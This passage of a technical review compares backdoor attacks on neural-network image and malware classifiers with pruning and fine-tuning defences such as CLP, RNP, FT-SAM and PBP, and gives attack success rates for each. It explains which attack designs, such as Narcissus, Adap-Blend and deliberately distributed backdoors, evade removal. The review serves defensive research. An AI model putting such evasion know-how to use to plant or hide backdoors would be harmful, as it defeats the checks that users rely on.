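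The threshold also limits how many neurons CLP can remove. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%, of any set of numbers can lie three or more standard deviations above the average. With a threshold of three standard deviations, CLP can therefore never remove more than 10% of a layer, and the same limit applies to the entropy and KL scores. A low count from these methods is partly a result of the threshold. Their success is still good evidence of concentration, because removing at most a tenth of each layer could easily have failed to stop the attacks.

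A neuron can have a high bound without being a backdoor neuron, because the bound covers the worst possible change to the image and not the trigger in particular. Some backdoor neurons also lack a high bound. Zheng and colleagues found that a narrower range of thresholds worked for the clean-label attack than for other attacks, and they suggest that its backdoor channels have less extreme weights.

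### Unlearning and recovering

RNP makes the network forget its normal task and then examines what is left. Li, Lyu and colleagues assume that the defender has 500 clean images, and proceed in three steps:

1. Train the network to increase its loss on the clean images, until its accuracy on them is no better than guessing. This changes individual weights throughout the network.
2. Freeze the damaged weights and give each neuron a mask between 0 and 1. Adjust only the masks to lower the loss on the same images.
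3. Return to the original network and remove the neurons whose masks have fallen furthest.

The idea relies on backdoor neurons responding to the trigger but staying inactive on clean images. Inactive neurons receive no direct gradient from those images, so the backdoor should survive while the normal task breaks down. Li, Lyu and colleagues report that the damaged network tends to assign every clean image to the attacker's target class. They think the masking step then reuses backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean ones. A simpler explanation may be enough. If backdoor neurons are now pushing clean images towards the wrong class, turning them down is an easy way to lower the loss.

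Either way, the backdoor neurons must have been active on clean images at some point, because otherwise they would have no effect on the network's output for the masks to reduce. Unlearning probably activates some of them, much as ANP's small changes do.

Against the BadNets patch, RNP lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.2% and clean accuracy from 93.4% to 92.2%. Both stages of training were necessary. The attack success rate stayed at 100% without unlearning, and removing the masks eliminated the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy to 40.5%.

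RNP worked less well when the attacker poisoned few images. It lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 84.8% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and from 92.4% to 56.3% at 0.5%. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that the backdoor neurons are then better hidden among clean ones. But when Zheng and colleagues pruned by entropy at 1% poisoning, the attack success rate for the BadNets patch fell from 99.9% to 0.9%, and clean accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 94.8%. At that rate, at least, separable backdoor neurons still existed, and a method with access to the poisoned data could find them. RNP's poor results are therefore more likely due to how it ranks neurons than to the backdoor having spread.

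### Weights too large for their clean task

*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) compared the size of each neuron's weights with the neuron's importance. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights, so neurons with large weights in a clean network tend to matter for accuracy. A backdoor neuron also has large weights, but removing it barely affects accuracy on clean inputs.

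Their method, MNP, looks for this mismatch by adjusting a mask $m_k$ for each neuron to minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{clean}}(m) + \lambda\sum_k m_k\lVert w_k\rVert_2$$

The penalty favors removing neurons that have large weights but matter little for clean images. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, removing a neuron whose weights have a norm of 5 lowers the penalty by 0.0025. The neuron is therefore removed if this would raise the clean loss by 0.001, but kept if it would raise the loss by 0.1. Removing a neuron with a norm of 1 lowers the penalty by only 0.0005, so that neuron is kept in both cases.

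This was enough for simple attacks. But some attacks in which the attacker controls training produced backdoor neurons with smaller weights, which were hard to distinguish from useless neurons. One such attack adds learned, nearly invisible noise. MNP therefore first shrinks the weights used to classify clean images, in a step similar to RNP's unlearning. It also makes a separate pass over the original network to identify the neurons needed for clean accuracy, and protects them.

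MNP lowered the input-aware attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.5% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 94.5%. Li, Jiang and Yi removed 30 neurons from every network regardless of the attack, which is 0.6% of the neurons in a ResNet-18. Removing 30 was usually enough to disable the backdoor, but they chose that number in advance, so it doesn't measure the backdoor's size.

They also removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on the clean task and the backdoor. Some neurons mattered only to the clean task or only to the backdoor, some to neither, and some to both. The existence of neurons that mattered to both, which they call hybrid filters, contradicts the assumption that a backdoor must avoid the neurons used for clean inputs. Standard attacks produced hybrid filters without any special effort by the attacker, and the networks still had high clean accuracy.

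### Other architectures

Most of the counts are for ResNet-18, but several of the methods also worked on other convolutional networks. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* reports removing BadNets backdoors from ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2. The share of neurons to prune varied by network. ResNet-18 needed about 5%, whereas MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of clean accuracy when more than 5% were pruned. The paper therefore recommends a fixed mask threshold instead of a fixed percentage.

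RNP also worked on VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2 but failed on EfficientNet-B0, another compact network. On EfficientNet-B0, stopping the BadNets patch attack with RNP lowered clean accuracy from 76.7% to 65.6%, and ANP lowered it to 34.3%. Li, Lyu and colleagues think the cause is that lightweight networks have sparse neurons. This would fit the spare-capacity explanation, since a network with little spare capacity might have to use the same neurons for the backdoor and for classifying clean images.

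But small size alone can't explain the failed test on EfficientNet-B0. MobileNet-V2 has fewer weights, and RNP removed the same backdoor from it while lowering clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Zheng and colleagues tested a much smaller network, WideResNet-28-1, which has roughly 0.4 million weights to ResNet-18's 11 million. Pruning by the KL score lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 1.6% and clean accuracy from 91.6% to 91.4%, so a backdoor can occupy separable neurons even in a very small network. The EfficientNet was also unusually inaccurate before pruning, so something about its design or training may have made pruning harmful.

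### Pruning with a reconstructed trigger

Neural Cleanse, the 2019 defence by Wang, Yao and colleagues, prunes the neurons that respond most to a reconstructed trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images from all other classes to that class. This patch is normally large, so if one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that class is probably the attacker's target and the patch a substitute for the trigger. Ranking neurons by their response to this patch is similar to ranking them by TAC.

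In the German traffic-sign network, Neural Cleanse had to remove almost 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer to cut the attack success rate from 97.4% to nearly zero, and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to about 91.5%. That share is much larger than the two or three neurons counted by later methods. The networks and data differ, and Neural Cleanse pruned within a single layer, while the later methods could prune wherever the backdoor depended on the fewest neurons. The same backdoor may depend on a few channels at one depth and affect many neurons at another, which would also explain why Neural Cleanse had to remove far fewer neurons from the last convolutional layer.

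The success of pruning also depends on how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the original. In one of the two face networks with triggers designed to excite particular neurons, the reconstruction was at least ten times smaller than the original and appeared elsewhere in the image, but it still produced the target class. After Wang, Yao and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked on 10.1% of images, while the original still worked on 87.3%. The two triggers acted partly through different neurons. A list of backdoor neurons is therefore specific to the trigger used to make it, and other neurons in the network may also produce the target class.

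Retraining was more effective for this network. Wang, Yao and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to some clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on these images for one pass. The original trigger's success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.7%.

### Protecting the neurons that clean inputs need

*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the neurons needed for clean predictions, protects them, and weakens the rest, so it doesn't have to find the backdoor neurons.

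They first estimate how much each neuron contributes to the network's answer on each clean image. For every image, the top quarter of neurons in a layer get grade 2, the next quarter get grade 1, and the other half get grade 0. A neuron's grade for a class depends on the grades it gets most often on images of that class, and its final grade is its highest for any class. Fine-Pruning could remove a neuron that matters to only one class, but this grading protects it.

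About 30% of neurons end up with grade 2. Keeping only those would harm accuracy, so the researchers try different random selections of grade 1 neurons to bring the set up to 60% of the network, and keep the selection with the highest accuracy. They then train the network on clean images with the other 40% switched off. Finally, they train a restricted and a full version together, so that useful weights outside the protected set can return. This requires clean data equal to about 10% of the original training set, much more than the pruning methods use.

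With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CL-Guard lowered the success rate of a blended attack from 98.2% to 0.4% and clean accuracy from 93.4% to 91.2%. When Xiao and colleagues protected random neurons instead, more of the backdoor survived and clean accuracy was lower, so the defense's performance depends on which neurons it protects.

CL-Guard doesn't require the backdoor to be small. In a network the size of ResNet-18, it initially switches off about 1,900 neurons, and the result would be much the same whether the backdoor occupied five of them or all of them. But most of the backdoor must lie outside the protected set. The hybrid filters that Li, Jiang and Yi found are a problem for this approach, because a neuron that serves both tasks could score highly on clean images and stay protected. Xiao and colleagues accept that some backdoor neurons may remain protected, and rely on the retraining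 to weaken their connections.

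## Twelve attacks and seventeen defences compared on the same networks

Most of the studies so far each tested one new defence, using their own attacks, networks and stopping rules, so their results are hard to compare. Xu and Koffas ran 12 attacks and 17 defences under the same settings. Several of these attacks hide the trigger in the image, or make triggered and clean images produce similar activations. Xu and Koffas wanted to know whether such backdoors still have prominent neurons, which respond to the trigger far more strongly than the rest.

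The main tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a default poisoning rate of 5%. Later tests used ResNet-18 on German traffic signs in 43 classes, and InceptionNeXt-Small, a newer convolutional network, on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes.

Four of the defences prune neurons (Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP), and five fine-tune the network. The other eight try to detect backdoored networks, triggered inputs or poisoned training images. The researchers tested only the nine that prune or fine-tune against all 12 attacks. They tested each of the other eight against at most three of the 12, plus an attack of their own, so the comparison is narrower than its totals suggest. Of the pruning defences, Fine-Pruning had clean images equal to 5% of the training set, ANP and RNP had 1%, and CLP had none.

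### Prominent neurons in ten attacks

Xu and Koffas plotted the trigger-activated change (TAC) of 512 neurons in a late convolutional layer. The values were much higher in backdoored networks than in benign ones, and a few neurons in the backdoored networks had far higher values than the rest. The activation maps in *BadNets* lacked this comparison with a benign network.

To test whether the backdoors depend on these neurons, the researchers removed every neuron whose TAC exceeded a threshold, and tried a range of thresholds. For each of the ten attacks they tested (all but DFST and DFBA), some threshold stopped the backdoor while clean accuracy stayed high. These backdoors therefore depend on neurons that a defender who had the trigger could remove with little loss of clean accuracy. The plots give results by threshold, so they don't show how many neurons had to be removed.

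### Pruning without the trigger

Real defenders have to find the neurons by other means. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after each pruning defence. Before any defence, every attack worked on at least 90% of triggered images.

| Attack | Trigger or method | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | different for every image | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
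| SSDT | different for every image, works only on chosen classes | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 4.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| DFBA | attacker edits one neuron in nearly every layer | 0.0% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| Bpp | faint change in pixel values | 18.9% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| DFST | change of visual style, with training that discourages simple features | 93.8% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 12.7% | 28.4% |
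| BadNets | small patch | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% | 33.9% |
| Clean-label | small patch, training labels left correct | 93.6% | 24.4% | 0.4% | 33.6% | 38.0% |
| Blended | noise mixed into the whole image | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 58.0% | 39.7% |
| AdvDoor | faint pattern with features of the target class | 98.7% | 28.8% | 6.1% | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Adap-Blend | picture mixed into the image, varied during training | 95.5% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 1.6% | 66.1% |
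| Narcissus | faint pattern with features of the target class, labels left correct | 96.5% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 84.5% |

The averages range from 0.8% to 84.5%, but a backdoor with a high average isn't necessarily distributed across many neurons. Pruning by TAC removed both Narcissus and Adap-Blend, so their backdoor neurons could be separated from the rest, but the practical methods failed to find them. Each of those methods looks for a typical property of backdoor neurons, such as inactivity on clean images or unusually large weights, and misses neurons that lack it.

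Inactivity on clean images was a particularly poor guide to which neurons carried the backdoor. Fine-Pruning left seven of the 12 attacks with success rates above 70%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested its two steps separately on a similar network. Pruning the least active neurons lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points, and all eight attacks they tried still succeeded more than 78% of the time. Most of the benefit came from the fine-tuning that followed. The inactive neurons that Liu and colleagues removed from their face and speech networks were evidently not typical of later image classifiers.

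*Temporal Poisoning* argues that pruning fails against its clean-label attack because correctly labelled images force the network to learn the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already use. That can't be true of all clean-label attacks, because CLP lowered the success rate of the clean-label patch attack to 0.4%, and pruning by TAC worked against Narcissus, which also leaves the labels correct.

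Small losses of clean accuracy after pruning are weak evidence that a backdoor shares neurons with normal behaviour, because defences also lower accuracy in networks without a working backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested eight defences on networks with a BadNets backdoor and on matching networks whose training data contained at most ten poisoned images, too few for the attack to work. Seven of the eight lowered clean accuracy on the harmless networks too, by between 0.1 and 5.7 points, and the eighth ruined them. ANP lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points when the researchers chose its threshold using the attack success rate, and by 6.4 when they chose it without that information. RNP stopped Adap-Blend but lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%. That larger loss is stronger evidence of shared neurons, though it may reflect a poor choice of neurons to prune.

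### Why some faint triggers are easy to remove

Pruning worked better on average against three attacks with hard-to-see triggers (WaNet, the input-aware attack and Bpp) than against BadNets, which uses a visible patch. Xu and Koffas suggest that a trigger that barely changes the pixels needs more influential features inside the network to change its output. If so, hiding the trigger in the image can produce prominent neurons for a reason unrelated to clean accuracy.

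AdvDoor and Narcissus also use faint triggers but were among the hardest to remove, so faintness can't be the whole explanation. Their triggers contain features that a network already associates with the target class. The network may therefore reuse its ordinary detectors for that class instead of learning strong new ones.

A separate measurement in an appendix fits this account. Xu and Koffas learned a mask for the outputs of the layer just before the class scores. The mask kept features that gave correct answers on clean images and set aside those that gave wrong ones. For WaNet, the input-aware attack and Bpp, the features set aside produced a much higher loss than the features kept. They take this as a sign of prominent backdoor features. The difference was smaller for AdvDoor, Adap-Blend and Narcissus, the three attacks with the highest averages in the table.

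Researchers could easily miss this pattern if they tested a defence on only one kind of attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends testing them against attacks with different kinds of stealth. Its examples are WaNet, which is hard to see in images but stands out in the activations, and Adap-Blend, which is visible in images but blends in with clean activations. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) describes the same trade-off.

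### Clean accuracy does not force concentration

Xu and Koffas also built a backdoor with no prominent neurons, which kept clean accuracy between 93% and 94% and an average attack success rate between 87% and 93% after pruning. A benign ResNet-18 in their tests reached 94.8%, and the backdoored networks were at most 1.4 points less accurate. Clean accuracy alone would give a user little reason to prefer a network with a concentrated backdoor.

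This refutes the strong form of the argument from stealth, in which any backdoor that keeps clean accuracy high must sit in a few neurons. It doesn't refute a weaker form, in which ordinary training tends to produce concentrated backdoors and clean accuracy is one of several influences. The attackers behind the other 11 trained backdoors could also have kept clean accuracy high with a distributed design, so the prominent neurons in ten of the 12 attacks need another explanation, such as the shape of the trigger or the way training strengthens whatever lowers the loss fastest.

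DFBA, at the opposite extreme, supports the same conclusion. The attacker edits a path of single neurons through the network, so the backdoor is about as concentrated as possible, yet DFBA's clean accuracy of 89.0% was the lowest of the 12 attacks. The network that the attack started from may partly explain the low figure, but the result still shows that a concentrated backdoor doesn't guarantee high clean accuracy.

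An attacker who worries only about validation tests can ignore how many neurons the backdoor uses, but one who expects the user to inspect the weights has a reason to avoid prominent neurons. If attackers cared about both kinds of stealth, backdoors would be less concentrated as a result.

### Why plain fine-tuning changes so little

Fine-tuning doesn't require a defender to decide which neurons to delete. Over the 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the five fine-tuning methods left an average attack success rate of 29%, the same as the four pruning methods. Plain fine-tuning left five attacks above 65%. Xu and Koffas conclude that fine-tuning generally works better than pruning, but their averages don't support this. They suggest that fine-tuning has the advantage because it can update all the neurons, while pruning alters only a few.

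FT-SAM, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2023, did much better than the other defences. It cut the average attack success rate to 5% and kept all 12 attacks below 25%. The highest rates were 24.0% for Narcissus and 22.4% for Adap-Blend.

Zhu and colleagues first asked why plain fine-tuning fails. They fine-tuned a network with a blended backdoor for 100 passes through clean images equal to 5% of the training data. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons, the size of most neurons' weights barely changed. The gradients were small for all the neurons, and about the same size for those with high and low TAC.

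This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning leaves backdoor neurons intact because they are inactive on clean images, since inactive neurons should have had smaller gradients than the rest. The result fits better with the explanation in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* that clean training has little to correct in a network that already classifies clean images well. The evidence is limited because Zhu and colleagues measured the gradients in one network, on one batch of 256 images.

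### How FT-SAM reaches the large weights

Zhu and colleagues also found that neurons with a high TAC tend to have large weights. FT-SAM uses this by adapting sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. The objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\,\le\,\rho} L(w+\epsilon), \qquad T_w = \mathrm{diag}\big(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|\big)$$

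where $L$ is the loss on clean images, $\epsilon$ is a harmful change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. Because of $T_w$, the limit applies to each weight's change relative to the weight's own size, so large weights may move further. Each training step has three parts:

1. Estimate the most harmful change from the gradient, using $\epsilon = \rho\,T_w^2\nabla L(w)\,/\,\lVert T_w\nabla L(w)\rVert_2$.
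2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed weights, $w+\epsilon$.
3. Go back to the original weights and update them with that gradient.

Suppose a network has two weights, 2 and 0.2, the loss has a slope of 0.1 with respect to each, and $\rho = 0.5$. The formula changes the large weight by about 1 and the small one by about 0.01, so a weight ten times as large changes 100 times as much.

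ANP searches for harmful weight changes in a similar way but then deletes the neurons it finds. FT-SAM instead trains the network to classify clean images correctly despite the changes. The clean loss is higher at the changed weights, so the gradient is no longer negligible. Zhu and colleagues found that neurons with higher TAC now had larger gradients, and that the neurons with the largest weights changed most.

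FT-SAM can update every weight, but much of its effect is on the prominent neurons that pruning tries to remove. Unlike pruning, it can change some of a neuron's weights and keep the others. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 4 for the trigger, a yellow square, and a weight of 1 for a wheel. Pruning removes both responses, while fine-tuning can reduce the 4 and keep the 1. This is an advantage for the hybrid filters that Li, Jiang and Yi found, which serve both the backdoor and the clean task.

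In the original tests on CIFAR-10, with ten attacks and 10% poisoning, FT-SAM lowered the average attack success rate from 95.7% to 2.5%, compared with 38.8% for plain fine-tuning and 30.1% for ANP. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1%, but two networks that started below 85% account for the gain. On the other eight, clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points on average. Xu and colleagues warn about this kind of result because they could turn the apparent gain from fine-tuning into a loss, or the reverse, by changing only the schedule for lowering the learning rate in training, even on networks without a working backdoor.

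Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned networks that ANP had already pruned:

| Attack | ANP alone | ANP, then plain fine-tuning | ANP, then FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 57.4% | 42.3% | 2.6% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 26.4% | 63.3% | 4.0% |
| Sample-specific | 16.2% | 35.5% | 4.2% |

In two of the three cases, plain fine-tuning partly restored the backdoor, as in the tests by Iwahana and colleagues. FT-SAM removed most of what ANP had missed, probably because it also changed the backdoor neurons that pruning had left.

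### More classes and larger images

FT-SAM's success on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to every dataset. Xu and Koffas tested eight of the attacks on the traffic signs and the ImageNet subset as well. These are the attack success rates after FT-SAM and after CLP, the only pruning method in this part of the comparison:

| Attack | FT-SAM, CIFAR-10 | FT-SAM, signs | FT-SAM, ImageNet | CLP, CIFAR-10 | CLP, signs | CLP, ImageNet |
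|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.8% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 49.0% | 0.5% | 64.9% |
| Blended | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 23.4% |
| WaNet | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 18.1% | 99.8% |
| Input-aware | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.6% | 84.5% |
| Bpp | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| SSDT | 0.6% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 1.2% | 19.3% | 94.0% |
| AdvDoor | 1.2% | 32.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% | 66.4% | 100% |
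| Narcissus | 24.0% | 54.6% | 83.4% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 86.4% |

On ImageNet, FT-SAM still removed five of the backdoors, but it barely affected AdvDoor and slightly strengthened Narcissus, which had started at 81.3%. CLP left the WaNet and input-aware backdoors at 99.8% and 84.5%, though it had nearly eliminated both on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet tests combined larger images, more classes and a different network. FT-SAM's default settings also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet to 46.5%, so Xu and Koffas shortened it to 25 passes through the data. They consider this harmless because FT-SAM usually finishes within 20 passes on CIFAR-10, but it may need more on ImageNet.

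A smaller test, which used an InceptionNeXt network trained on CIFAR-10 and the same kind of trigger as AdvDoor, separates some of these causes. CLP left the attack success rate at 96.6%, while FT-SAM lowered it from 96.8% to 2.4%. The network's design therefore probably explains much of CLP's failure, while FT-SAM's failure on ImageNet more likely comes from the data or the shorter fine-tuning. The traffic-sign results support the role of the data, because FT-SAM left AdvDoor at 32.3% and Narcissus at 54.6% even though the network was a ResNet-18. But AdvDoor's trigger was also twice as strong on the signs as on CIFAR-10.

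### Widening the gap between class scores

A defence can also avoid searching for neurons by limiting what the trigger can do to the class scores. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, train the network until the suspected target class scores far below the top class on every clean image from another class. A trigger then has to raise the target class's score much further to change the answer.

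The defender first makes the network unlearn the clean images, as in RNP, and takes the class that it then favours as the likely target. This picked the right class in all the tests that Yang and colleagues ran. For suspected class $c$ and class scores $z_j$, the margin is

$$M(x) = z_c(x) - \max_{j\neq c} z_j(x)$$

which is negative when some other class leads. The main part of the loss is $\max(0,\,M(x)+r)$, with $r=3$, so it penalises any clean image of another class on which the target class trails by less than 3. Another part keeps the correct class ahead of its nearest rival. All the network's weights can change during this stage. The defender then looks at the final layer, removes the inputs whose weights for the target class changed most, and fine-tunes the network on clean images.

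The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) explains why training on clean images can stop a trigger that the defender has never seen. Let $v$ be the change that the trigger causes in the outputs of the last hidden layer, $w_c$ the final-layer weights of the target class, and $w_b$ those of the strongest other class on the clean image. Then

$$M(\delta(x)) - M(x) \;\le\; (w_c-w_b)\cdot v \;\le\; \lVert w_c-w_b\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$$

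If the clean margin is negative and its absolute value exceeds the right-hand side, the trigger can't make the network choose the target class. The number of neurons doesn't appear in this bound. In the earlier example with 512 channels, a trigger added 10 to the target class's score by using either five channels or all of them. Both designs would fail if the target class trailed by more than 10 on clean images.

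But the bound doesn't guarantee protection in practice, because the defender can't calculate $v$ without the trigger. Yang and colleagues chose a margin of 3 because it worked in their experiments. A wide margin also isn't enough, since doubling every class score would double both the margin and the trigger's effect. In the networks they examined, training shrank the trigger's shift and turned it away from the direction that favours the target class, which is a better sign of protection than the margin alone.

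On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Logit-Margin Repulsion lowered the average attack success rate over nine attacks from 96.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy from 95.6% to 95.0%. RNP left an average success rate of 13.6%, almost entirely because it had no effect on DFST. Fine-Pruning also left DFST at 100%, while Logit-Margin Repulsion lowered it to 0.7%. In the comparison by Xu and Koffas, however, RNP reduced DFST to 12.7%. Yang and colleagues inserted the DFST backdoor in deep layers and report that this weakened several defences, so a result for a named attack depends on how the researchers carried it out.

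They also tested the margin separately on a BadNets backdoor, using so little clean data and such a low learning rate that plain fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 92.7%. Raising the required margin from 1 to 10 lowered the rate from 69.6% to 4.8%. The rate was 9.8% when they kept the correct class ahead of the other classes without singling out the target class, and 0.7% when they combined the two methods. Clean accuracy stayed above 96% throughout.

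On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the method also lowered the average attack success rate, from 94.2% to 0.7%. With so few classes, this result doesn't show that the method would succeed on the 200 classes where FT-SAM struggled. On 100 classes of Tiny ImageNet, it lowered the success rate of a blended attack from 99.1% to 0.1%, but the network classified only 55.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 73.6% of clean ones. Some of this difference may come from the blended pattern covering up the object, but the trigger could still cause errors after it had stopped producing the target class.

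Pruning can even activate a dormant backdoor. In a network that Yang and colleagues tested, removing half of the channels to make the network smaller raised the attack success rate from 0.4% to almost 100%. When they applied Logit-Margin Repulsion before pruning, the rate rose only to 1.5%. They didn't test Narcissus, Adap-Blend or a deliberately distributed backdoor, so the prediction that the method works regardless of how many neurons carry the backdoor is still based on the bound.

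## Malware classifiers and shared training: are the gradients sparse too?

The image studies looked for backdoors in finished networks. Another argument for concentration, based on training, is that if each training step noticeably changes only a few weights, learning a backdoor should too. Defences for malware classifiers and for networks that many parties train together both rely on this idea, but they use it to look for the backdoor in opposite places.

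### What makes a gradient sparse

The gradient has one coordinate for each weight, and its length is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Researchers call a gradient sparse when a small share of the coordinates accounts for most of its length, even if none of the others is exactly zero. One way to measure this is the share of the squared length that the $k$ largest coordinates hold:

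$$S_k(g) = \frac{\sum_{i\in\mathrm{top}\,k} g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

Here are three possible gradients for a network with 1,000 weights:

| Gradient | Share of squared length in the ten largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| Ten coordinates of 1 and 990 of 0.02 | 96% |
| Coordinates that follow a normal distribution around zero | about 8% |
| All coordinates equal | 1% |

Only the top row is clearly sparse. A histogram of the normally distributed gradient would also peak at zero, so a peak alone is weak evidence of sparsity.

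Sparse gradients don't imply that the finished network depends on few neurons. Each gradient coordinate corresponds to one weight, and ResNet-18 has 11 million weights in 4,800 channels. The largest 1% of coordinates would cover 110,000 weights, enough for about 23 in every channel. The gradient also describes only one training step. A weight with a gradient of 0.02 in the same direction for 1,000 steps moves as far as one with a gradient of 1 for 20 steps, and a weight whose gradient alternates between 1 and −1 ends up where it started. After training, the neurons a backdoor depends on may have almost no gradient, as Zhu and colleagues found when fine-tuning a backdoored network on clean images.

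### Repairing a malware classifier

A malware classifier uses a program's features, such as the permissions it requests, to decide whether the program is malicious. The attacker wants the classifier to label malware as harmless when it carries the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues designed PBP for a user who has a classifier from someone else and a small set of clean programs, but doesn't know the trigger.

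The experiments use two datasets. EMBER contains features of 1.1 million Windows programs, and the attack on it works for any malware with the trigger. The AndroZoo sample contains 149,534 Android apps, about 90% of them harmless, and the attack on it protects only one family of malware. In both cases the attacker contributes altered samples but can't change their labels. The main network has three hidden layers with 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 neurons.

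PBP works in four steps:

1. Train a new network from scratch on the clean programs, with a penalty for differing from the backdoored network's layer statistics.
2. In each layer, mark the coordinates with the largest gradients, by default the top 5%.
3. Return to the backdoored network and add random noise to its weights.
4. Fine-tune it on the clean programs, and in alternate steps reverse the updates of the marked coordinates.

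The loss in step 1 is

$$L_{\mathrm{re}} = L_{\mathrm{ce}} + \alpha\sum_l\Big(\lVert\mu_l-\tilde\mu_l\rVert_2+\lVert\sigma_l^2-\tilde\sigma_l^2\rVert_2\Big)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy, $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the means and variances of the neurons in layer $l$ of the backdoored network, and the symbols with a tilde are those of the new one. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty.

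The statistics that batch normalisation stores during training can hold a trace of the trigger, and the KL score also relies on this trace. Nguyen and colleagues describe matching these statistics, but their formula compares the two networks on the same batch of clean programs, so triggered inputs contribute nothing to the comparison.

Marks from one network also may not apply to another. Neuron 17 in a new network would normally be unrelated to neuron 17 in the backdoored one. Matching the statistics neuron by neuron creates some correspondence, but two neurons can have the same mean and variance and still respond to different programs.

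The reversed step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m\odot\nabla L_{\mathrm{ce}}(\theta), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}-1 & \text{if coordinate } i \text{ is marked}\\ \phantom{-}1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, a marked weight has a gradient of 0.5 and an unmarked one has a gradient of −0.2. An ordinary step changes the marked weight by −0.05 and the unmarked one by +0.02. A reversed step changes them by +0.05 and +0.02. If the gradients barely change between the two steps, the marked weight returns to about its original value, while the unmarked one increases by about 0.04. Nguyen and colleagues use the same cancellation in their proof that the method converges.

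So with strict alternation, PBP mostly keeps the marked weights near the values they had after step 3. Perhaps the noise does much of the damage to the backdoor, and the reversed steps stop fine-tuning from repairing it. The researchers found that more noise lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy.

### Results on the two datasets

For the main results, Nguyen and colleagues set aside clean programs equal to 10% of the training data:

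| Dataset and poisoning rate | ASR before | ASR after plain fine-tuning | ASR after PBP | Clean accuracy, before → after PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0% → 96.6% |
| EMBER, 1% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 15.4% | 98.9% → 96.5% |
| EMBER, 2% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 99.0% → 96.6% |
| EMBER, 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 17.6% | 99.0% → 96.4% |
| AndroZoo, 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 98.5% → 96.8% |
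| AndroZoo, 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 98.6% → 96.9% |
| AndroZoo, 2% | 99.5% | 100% | 4.7% | 98.6% → 96.6% |
| AndroZoo, 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% | 98.6% → 96.9% |

In the abstract, Nguyen and colleagues describe a reduction from 100% to "almost 0%", but in this table only AndroZoo at 5% poisoning fits that description. Clean accuracy also fell by about two points. Because the classifiers made so few errors to begin with, this more than doubled the error rate on AndroZoo and more than tripled it on EMBER. Most of the added errors were harmless programs flagged as malware.

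With clean data equal to only 1% of the training set, a setting the abstract also mentions, PBP lowered the attack success rate on AndroZoo to between 0.7% and 4%, but clean accuracy fell to between 91.3% and 95.7%. Labeling every app harmless would give an accuracy of about 90%.

Training the repaired AndroZoo classifiers for another 20 passes on the clean data recovered 0.7 to 1.4 points of the lost accuracy, and the attack success rate stayed below 9%. In the tests by Iwahana and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuning sometimes brought a pruned backdoor back almost completely.

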